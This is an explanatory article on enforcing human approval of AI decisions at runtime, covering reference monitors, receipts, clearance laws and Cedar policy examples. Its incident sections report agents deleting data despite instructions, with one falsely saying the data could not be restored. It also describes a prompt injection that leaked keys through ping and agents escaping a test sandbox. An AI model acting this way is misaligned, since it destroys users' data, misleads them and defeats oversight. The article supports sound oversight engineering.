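# Enforcing human clearance of automated AI decisions at runtime

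## What a clearance rule is, and why writing it down does not enforce it

Runtime enforcement of human clearance means using software to hold back certain decisions by an AI system until a person approves them. Runtime is when the system works on live cases, after engineers have designed it and before auditors review it. The requirement for human approval comes mostly from law and company policy, while most techniques for enforcing it were developed in computer security, where people have spent half a century building programs that cannot act without permission.

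An *automated decision* is an output of an AI system, such as a decision to stop a benefit, make a payment or delete a database, that changes something for a person or an organisation once another system, the *executor*, carries it out. For example, a model's finding that a claimant no longer qualifies for a benefit changes nothing until a payment system acts on it. *Clearance* is a named person's approval of one particular decision before it takes effect. Approving next month's decisions in bulk, or signing off on a decision the day after it takes effect, does not count as clearance here. A *clearance rule* forbids the executor from carrying out decisions of a stated kind without clearance.

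Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI system that makes 20,000 decisions a week. Most of them renew a payment, raise it or record a new address. But 4%, or 800 a week, stop or cut somebody's payment, and the agency's rule is that a caseworker must clear each one. The agency is the *operator*, its caseworkers are the *reviewers*, and the condition "stops or cuts a payment" is the rule's *trigger*. A claimant whose rent depends on the money also has a stake in the rule, as does a regulator. An *outside verifier* is anyone who wants to check whether the agency followed the rule without having to take the agency's word for it.

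### Before, during or after

People use "human oversight" for several arrangements, but only prior approval satisfies a clearance rule. The arrangements have different results when the human does nothing. Suppose the caseworker is off sick. If she has to approve each cut beforehand, the cuts wait for her. If her job is to watch cuts go through on a screen and stop any that look wrong, all 160 of that day's cuts go through unwatched. If she reviews a sample the following month, the claimants have already missed a payment by the time she opens the first file. Engineers often call prior approval a "human in the loop" and watching a "human on the loop".

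The other two arrangements are also useful. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, want people to be able to limit what they delegate at the start, intervene while an agent is working, and contest the result afterwards. Prior approval also takes time, and the delay is easiest to justify where a mistake is hard to undo, such as wrongly stopping a payment, which can lead to someone losing a tenancy, rather than recording a wrong address, which a phone call can fix.

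Watching an AI system becomes less effective as the system does more on its own. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It describes how greater autonomy leaves users fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect. In some of its cases, the user tried to redirect the agent and failed, and the behaviour stopped only when someone intervened from outside the conversation.

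### Four strengths of the same rule

The agency can put its rule in four places, and the wording may be identical in all of them.

| Where the rule sits | At the benefits agency | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| A policy document | A sentence in the staff manual | Engineers and staff build and work accordingly |
| The model's prompt | The same sentence in the text that the model receives with each case | The model follows it every time |
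| The application | A window with "approve" and "reject" buttons | Every cut goes through that window |
| A barrier | The payment system refuses any cut that lacks a valid clearance | The barrier's code works, and nobody can get round it |

A written policy does not by itself stop an uncleared decision from taking effect. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, distinguishes an organisation's goal, the mechanism for meeting it and the evidence that the mechanism ran, and points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. The agency's manual could pass an inspection in a week when all 800 cuts went out without anyone reading them.

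Prompt instructions are easier to mistake for enforcement, because most of the time they work.

### Agents that were told to wait

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) described screenshots from Lemkin that also mention a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

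Much of the popular version of this story rests on the agent's own output, which included a confession that it had panicked and ignored instructions. That output is poor evidence, because it also included a false claim that Lemkin could not restore the data, and he then restored it. The deletion itself is not in doubt, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it and called it "unacceptable". In response, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both changes remove the agent's ability to delete live data, which a stricter instruction would not have done.

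The second case has a better-documented cause. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who according to Fortune (2026) directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work, asked an agent running on the software OpenClaw to go through her mailbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The instruction had worked on a small test mailbox. On her real mailbox, the agent began deleting emails and kept going while she messaged it from her phone for three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to the computer to halt it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails.

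Yue blamed compaction for losing the instruction. A language model can read only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to see whether compaction could lose the instruction. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox, tools for reading and deleting mail, and the same instruction to wait. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent then deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction.

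When the experimenters restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions out of 100. That number is more worrying for the benefits agency, because the agency can easily repeat its rule with every case. However, the test used only one open model. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional mail, so the restated instruction may have conflicted with the summary.

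Engineers can at least reduce forgetting. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such side instructions on average, but storing the instructions separately and adding them back to the summary raised this above 90%. A clearance rule tells an AI what to leave alone, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real user sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

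Agents overstep in short tasks as well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four recent models through 286 tasks in a test environment that deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their material (17.6%). The tasks were derived from 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the overall rate should not be taken as the rate for everyday work.

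No one has measured well how common the problem is in daily use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 13.0% of them the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys them. Still, they suggest that Lemkin's and Yue's experiences were not isolated cases.

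There is still a case for putting the rule in the prompt. Over the eighteen months that Mittal and colleagues covered, failures to follow instructions and agreed plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%. Zhang and colleagues found less overstepping in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), although that is a correlation. The agency should tell its model about the rule, if only so that the model presents fewer proposed cuts as final. But a model that obeyed 99 times in 100 would still cut eight payments a week without clearance, more than 400 a year, and the prompt would not alert anyone to which ones.

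Better models would reduce that number without removing its cause. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same stream of input as the untrusted material it is supposed to govern. A letter in a claimant's file and the agency's instruction are both text to the model, so the letter can override even a carefully worded instruction.

### From a question on the screen to a barrier

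An approval window is an improvement because ordinary program code displays it, so it does not depend on the model following an instruction. It only helps with the commands it covers, however. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly let one harmless-looking command, `ping`, run without it. `ping` checks whether another computer is reachable, and it first sends that computer's name over the network to find it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys, put them into such a name and run `ping`, sending the keys to an attacker without any approval window appearing.

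At the agency, the equivalent would be a nightly batch job that writes straight to the payment system and never opens the caseworkers' window, even if that window works perfectly. A barrier differs because the executor itself depends on it, so a cut without a valid clearance fails whichever program sends it. The *gate* is the software that checks each proposed decision and lets it through, refuses it or holds it for clearance. A *bypass* is any route, accidental or deliberate, by which a decision that needs clearance takes effect without it.

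### The reference monitor

Security engineers have a standard for what a gate must be like, and it is older than the personal computer. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different rights to secret information to share one machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a single hostile user could modify the operating system so as to bypass or suspend its controls, and that security added to a finished system was unlikely to hold. The study's answer was the *reference monitor*, a check that stands between every program and everything the program might touch. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, lists three properties, the first of which is easier to grasp as two:

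- **The check always runs.** Every one of the 20,000 weekly decisions goes through the gate, including the 19,200 that turn out to need no clearance. A gate that saw only the decisions that the model had marked as cuts would leave the model to decide when the rule applies.
- **No route leads round it.** The batch job, the administrator's console and the emergency script all meet the same refusal.
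- **Nobody can tamper with it.** Neither the model nor a caseworker can edit the gate's code, its copy of the rule or its list of reviewers.
- **It is "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests".** Someone can examine all of it and become confident that it does what it should.

Like the other three properties, smallness has a practical purpose: it makes the gate possible to examine in full, which matters because testing cannot prove that it is secure. Anderson was scathing about the "tiger teams" who broke into systems to find their flaws, because when such a team fails, the owner learns only that the state of the system is unknown. Confidence has to come from examining the whole mechanism, and nobody can examine the whole of a very large program, let alone a language model. *Ring-0 by Default* also warns about using a second AI model as the gate, since that model would still be reading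 text that the first one controls.

The US standards institute NIST includes a reference monitor in its catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *AC-25* gives the control's text, which repeats the three properties almost word for word. The same page lists the control under none of NIST's baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency could adopt the full high-impact set and still have no reference monitor.

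A perfect reference monitor will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Irvine states that the concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate. If the agency's trigger covers payments that stop but not payments "suspended pending review", the gate will let the suspensions through every week while correctly enforcing the rule it was given.

### Who causes a bypass

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, whether it might misbehave because of error, manipulation or goals of its own. These causes still matter to whoever builds the gate, because each one puts a different part of the gate at risk.

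In the everyday case, the model makes a mistake. It labels a cut as a "recalculation", and a gate that relies on the label never holds the decision. A model can also be manipulated by text that someone else wrote. For example, an estranged relative sends in a letter that says "a caseworker has already approved this change", and the model copies the claim into its output as fact. To guard against both, the gate must take its facts from the payment records and its clearances from the reviewers, and nothing of importance from the model. A capable agent may also look for weaknesses in the gate itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI, with some of their safeguards reduced, escaped their isolated environment through shared infrastructure and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

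Employees mostly bypass a gate because they are busy. A developer gives the month-end job an administrator's password so that it will finish on time, or a supervisor lends out her login before a holiday. (A reviewer who approves everything unread defeats the rule as well, but by going through the gate.)

The operator is the hardest party to guard against. The agency's management might switch the gate off for a weekend to clear a backlog of 3,000 held cuts, and its technicians have the passwords to do so and to alter the logs afterwards. No program running on the agency's own machines can reliably prevent this. An outside verifier can only hope for evidence that is difficult to fake, and most of that evidence relies on two cryptographic tools.

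### Hashes, signatures and the division of labour

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A public formula turns any file into a string of fixed length (64 characters in a common version). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a caseworker clears a cut of £40 and the payment system then receives a cut of £400, the hashes of the two decisions will not match.

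A *public-key signature* shows who vouched for that fingerprint. The caseworker holds a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. She uses the secret key to sign the hash of the decision. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from her secret key and belongs to that exact decision, but cannot use the public key to forge another. A signed record that ties one clearance to one exact decision is a *receipt*. The signature proves only which key was used, so a colleague who borrows the caseworker's key card can produce a valid one.

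The gate usually has two parts. A *policy decision point* checks whether a decision meets the trigger and, if so, whether it has a valid clearance. A *policy enforcement point* blocks the action unless the decision point permits it. Surapani and colleagues place enforcement at the moment when an agent calls an outside tool, where a plan turns into an effect. Separating the two parts lets the agency amend its rule in one place without changing the part that blocks payments, which can stay small enough to check line by line. It also creates a new way to fail, because the enforcement point may not get a response from the decision point. A gate that *fails closed* blocks the action in that case. If the decision point crashes on a Friday evening, the cuts wait until someone repairs it, and the claimants are paid as before.

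## What the law requires a person to clear

The benefits agency's rule requires a caseworker to approve each cut before it takes effect. Legislators seldom write rules this clear. They use terms like "human oversight", "human intervention" or "human involvement", none of which necessarily means prior approval. To know whether a law requires a gate, an engineer has to find out which decisions it covers and whether a person must act before the decision takes effect. The law may also set conditions for what counts as involvement and for the evidence that the operator keeps.

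### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. An annex to the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the agency's system would be high-risk if the agency were in the EU. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The agency is a deployer, and would also be a provider if it had built the system itself.

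The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to stop the system.

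These are all abilities, and Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use them on a given decision before it takes effect. The word "reverse" suggests that the drafters expected some outputs to take effect first. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a claimant's lawyer has a good argument that stopping someone's income requires prior approval. A provider could answer that a stop button and quick repayment are also proportionate, and the wording does not settle which of them is right.

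According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise its own staff as it likes, but it must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions make prior approval an oversight measure, the agency therefore has a legal duty to carry it out.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For most systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name the person who reviewed a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI share the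 work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, similarly warns companies that an organisational chart is not an oversight control, and that the evidence of oversight is a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happened.

### Two people for a biometric match

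One paragraph of Article 14 is a clearance rule in the strict sense. It covers *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans, a steward may not turn a visitor away just because the system raised an alert or one colleague checked it and agreed.

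Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that the two people may come from one organisation or several, and that one of them may be the person operating the system. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty. Recital 73 also suggests that automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record the two checks. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced the match, and the identity of the people who verified it.

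The two-person rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the Act's strictest rule may not apply where a mistake does the most harm. Anyone building a gate for a border agency has to check national law before deciding how many approvals to require.

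Police searches of recorded footage come under a different rule. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. Because they can make the request up to 48 hours after the search, the rule does not require a person to clear the search beforehand. The authorisation also covers only the use of the system, not what the police then do with the result. Article 26 separately forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

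### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

None of these AI Act duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as benefits, hiring and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

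A provider that lawfully put a particular type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such older systems comply. The scope of "high-risk" is also still unsettled. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the time of the Omnibus, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

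### How authorities and standards bodies read Article 14

Spain's AI supervisory agency has come closest to interpreting the general duty as a clearance requirement. Its guide to human oversight, which has no legal force, compares human validation of every action with human correction afterwards (AESIA, 2025). For high-risk uses, it usually recommends validation, even when the volume is large. It advises against relying on later correction because damage to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, similar to the benefits agency, a system proposes amounts of aid for families and a public official validates them one by one. The guide also recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took.

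However, AESIA lets the deployer choose how much autonomy to give the system, and "usually recommended" does not mean "required". An agency that ignored the guide would need to give its regulator a good explanation, but ignoring the guide would not in itself break the law.

European standards may carry more weight. Once the EU cites a standard for the Act in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The EU has not yet cited an oversight standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the European draft prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October, and DIN still listed it as a draft in November. The companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May.

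In the oversight draft's table of contents, DIN lists three general categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval of each decision is not among them. A heading on "technical prevention" of unreviewed outputs appears only in the part on remote biometric identification. The headings are weak evidence, since a clause on alerts could still require the system to wait for an answer, and the committee may revise the text after the comments. But the division matches the Act, which requires in general that people be able to intervene, and for biometric matches that software block unreviewed results.

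Some engineers think the general duty already implies more. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post that also promotes its author's software, Henri Sirkkavaara discusses AI agents that can read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless alone, while the sequence amounts to theft. Sirkkavaara concedes that the Act prescribes no technical architecture, but argues that oversight of such an agent is effective only if software allows each consequential action, refuses it or sends it to a person, and records why. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, objected that supervisors do not regulate banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes, and that always requiring approval in advance would destroy much of an agent's usefulness. Sirkkavaara replied that people would see only the riskiest actions.

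That reply answers the complaint about workload, but it doesn't show that Article 14 requires a barrier. The Act requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator has to decide how to test for that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well the oversight works. The agency could pass a checklist by naming a trained caseworker and showing that she has a stop button, while an experiment might reveal that she never had time to press it.

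### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

EU operators must already follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit has such an effect. The data protection authorities' joint *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) treat this right as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. Where the prohibition applies, it works much like a clearance rule, because a human has to take part before the decision is made.

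The prohibition has three exceptions. An operator may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, but this can happen after the decision has taken effect. The third exception matters most for a public agency. German social law, for example, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision when nothing about the case calls for an official to deal with it individually. The same cut could therefore require human clearance in one member state but not in another.

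Token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They also advise operators to record in their impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage. The GDPR itself requires operators to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it does not require a log of who approved what.

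The EU Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to the customer under Article 22. The national court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court of Justice did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

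For the benefits agency, the ruling means that an approval button at the end of the process may come too late. Suppose the agency buys fraud scores from a contractor, and caseworkers stop the payment in 98 of every 100 cases above a certain score. A court could find that the contractor's software had already made the decision, even though a caseworker signed off on every one of those cuts.

Article 22 still applies in its current form, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and making the contract exception easier to use. The proposal is part of a separate package on data and cybersecurity, which the law firm Freshfields expects to be agreed in the first half of 2027.

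### The UK's meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

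The larger change is that an operator may now take most significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards can all come after the decision takes effect. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that rest even partly on sensitive data such as health records. A British agency that stopped a disability benefit based on a medical file would need meaningful human involvement, unless the claimant had explicitly consented or the law authorised the automation for reasons of substantial public interest. If the agency withdrew a housing payment because of somebody's income, it could let the software decide and involve a person only if the claimant asked.

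The statute does not list what makes human involvement meaningful. In its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, written under the older law, the UK regulator expected reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available data and have real power to go against it. Approving a recommendation without reading it fails that test, although the operator's database would record the same approval whether or not the reviewer had read it.

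### California: a right to opt out, and a rule for clinicians

One California rule lets businesses choose whether to involve a person in a decision, and another requires health insurers to involve one. The first is a set of regulations on *automated decision-making technology* from the state's privacy agency. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover businesses' decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, but not decisions by public bodies such as a state benefits agency.

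The regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is the most concrete definition in any of the laws compared here. The regulations are also narrower in reach than the SCHUFA ruling. Earlier drafts would have covered tools that substantially helped a human to decide, but the agency dropped this coverage from the final text.

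A business can still use the technology to make decisions without involving a person. It must notify people before using it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception lets the business offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. Someone who doesn't opt out can receive a fully automated refusal. The business must keep its risk assessments for at least five years and records of consumers' requests for two.

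The second rule, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), is much stricter. It has applied to the state's health insurers since January 2025. AI and other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve a request, so the law requires a person only for decisions that go against the request, as with the benefits agency.

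State law also provides some of the evidence. When an insurer refuses care, its notice to the treating doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, and state regulators may inspect the software. A gate must also meet the deadlines, generally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. The law forbids software to delay or deny care, so an insurer can't comply by leaving difficult requests in a queue that no clinician opens.

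### Military decisions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exclusion remains in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the United States, the main text is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an internal policy reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not mean that a person approves each strike. Senior officials must review and approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

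After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not mention the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). Without a text, nobody can tell which decisions the agreement covers or whether "involved" means a person must approve them beforehand.

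### Which of these laws require a barrier

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a person act before the effect? | What makes the person count | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general oversight of high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly | Competence, training, authority, and the ability to override or stop | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
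| EU AI Act, remote biometric matches | Starts December 2027 | Yes, two people, with possible exemptions for police, border and asylum work | Each verifies the match separately | Log identifies both people |
| GDPR Article 22, significant decisions | In force | Yes, unless contract, consent or a specific law allows full automation | Authority, competence, and attention to all relevant data | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
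| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, significant decisions | In force | Only where sensitive data plays a part, with exceptions | "Meaningful" involvement | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
| California automated decision-making rules | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | No, a business can offer an opt-out or an appeal | Can interpret the output, analyses it, and can change the decision | Risk assessments and records of requests |
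| California SB 1120, refusals of care | In force | Yes | Licensed, clinically competent, and considers the individual patient | Named professional in the notice to the doctor |
| US Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | Internal policy | Not for each use of force | "Appropriate" human judgment | Senior review of the weapon |

None of these texts expressly requires a technical barrier. The two-person biometric rule comes closest, because oversight measures must *ensure* that nobody acts on an unverified match, and the draft European standard treats preventing this as a task for software. SB 1120 requires a human decision before the outcome takes effect but leaves the insurer to arrange it. Article 22 of the GDPR does the same for data controllers where no exception applies. A competent person with the power to intervene satisfies the wording of the AI Act's general duty. The benefits agency's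 rule that a caseworker must clear every cut is therefore stricter than Article 14, although the Spanish guide would recommend it.

The case for a barrier is strongest under the laws that forbid an outcome. If an insurer's overnight job sends one denial that no clinician has seen, the insurer has broken SB 1120, no matter how good its staff manual is or how many other denials its clinicians read.

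## Writing the rule so that software can apply it

A caseworker can fill the gaps in an instruction to clear "any decision that stops or cuts a payment". She knows that a suspension counts, and she can ask her manager about a correction of two pence. Software can only apply written conditions to facts it can read at that moment, so someone at the agency has to settle these questions before the gate runs. Most of this work is finding where the instruction is vaguer than it looks, and very little of it is programming.

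### From a sentence to seven fields

Koch proposes rewriting any candidate rule as a *control tuple*, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The letters stand for the actor, the kind of action, the resource or outside effect, the precondition, the gate's decision, the evidence it leaves, and the accountable owner. The gate can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, rewrite it, or only log it.

Koch's worked example is a procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. One of its rules requires human approval for purchases above EUR 5,000, a figure Koch chose for illustration. The table shows the seven fields filled in for that rule and for the benefits agency's rule.

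| Field | Procurement agent | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent | The AI system, and any other program that can change payments |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Change an award |
| Resource or effect | The company's money | A claimant's future payments |
| Precondition | Amount is EUR 5,000 or less, or a person has approved the order | No payment falls, or a caseworker has cleared the change |
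| Decision | Allow if the precondition holds, otherwise escalate | Allow if the precondition holds, otherwise hold for a caseworker |
| Evidence | Approval token, requester's identity, time, entry in a log that nobody can alter | Signed receipt for that exact change |
| Owner | Head of procurement | Head of benefit decisions |

Filling in the fields soon reveals ambiguities in the sentence, such as whether EUR 5,000 includes tax and how to treat a subscription that costs EUR 450 a month, or EUR 5,400 a year.

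The action is the hardest field for the agency to define. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The agency's software can reduce someone's income by lowering the amount, setting an end date, suspending the award or adding a deduction for an old debt. A list of forbidden commands will probably omit one of these. Defining a cut by its effect is safer. The gate compares the claimant's payment schedule before and after the change, payday by payday, and treats any drop as a cut. This comparison misses a changed bank account number, which sends the same amount to someone else, so the agency needs a separate rule for that.

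The owner has to answer these questions. An engineer who decides alone that a deduction is not a cut has changed the agency's policy, and nobody will notice until a claimant complains. Koch proposes that organisations check whether the translated rule keeps the meaning of the original or reduces it to a misleading shortcut.

### Which rules suit a gate

Koch considers a rule a strong candidate for a gate only if software can detect the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to compute, the organisation can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. It also helps if the harm is hard to undo and if the log can clearly record what happened.

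The EUR 5,000 rule easily passes the test, since the amount is available before the agent places the order and the gate only has to compare two numbers. Koch's procurement example also requires that the ranking of suppliers stay fair, explainable and open to challenge. This requirement fails the test because no precise check before each order could capture it, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The test is a heuristic that Koch has not tried on live systems.

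A clearance rule works best when its trigger is much simpler than the judgement the reviewer has to make. The benefits rule passes because the gate only has to detect a drop in payment and a valid clearance. The caseworker makes the difficult judgement about whether to cut or stop somebody's income. A rule that a person must clear "any unfair cut" would fail, because the software would have to recognise unfairness before it could request a clearance.

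Koch adds that runtime rules work best when the design already limits what the agent can do. If the agency's model has no access to bank account numbers, nobody has to write a rule about when it may change them.

### The benefits rule in Cedar

Engineers can write such a rule in a *policy language*, a small language for permissions. This keeps permissions out of the application's own code, so people can read and change them separately. Two well-known policy languages are Rego, from the open-source project Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, from Amazon. In *Cedar* (2024), Cedar's designers compared the two. They judged Cedar at least as readable, which they admitted was subjective, and measured it to be much faster. Companies already apply Cedar to AI agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that intercepts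 an agent's calls to its tools and checks each one against Cedar policies.

Every Cedar request names a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts. The agency's rule takes two policies:

```
// A change that lowers no payment needs no clearance.
permit (
  principal == System::"benefits-ai",
  action == Action::"changeAward",
  resource
)
when { context.largestDropPence == 0 };

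// Any change may go ahead with a valid clearance.
permit (
  principal == System::"benefits-ai",
  action == Action::"changeAward",
  resource
)
when { context has clearance && context.clearance.isValid };
```

Before it calls Cedar, the gate uses the payment records to work out the largest drop on any payday, and checks the signature on the clearance. It counts in whole pence because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, a restriction listed in AWS's *Limitations*. Neither policy mentions refusal, because Cedar denies whatever no policy permits. It therefore denies an uncleared cut, and any kind of change that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

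An engineer might find it more natural to let the AI system change any award and then add an exception:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"changeAward", resource)
when { context.largestDropPence > 0 }
unless { context.clearance.isValid };
```

This version has a dangerous flaw, although it looks equivalent. When a cut arrives with no clearance, the field `context.clearance` does not exist, and reading it causes an error. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, so it skips the prohibition written to stop uncleared cuts, and the general permission lets the cut through.

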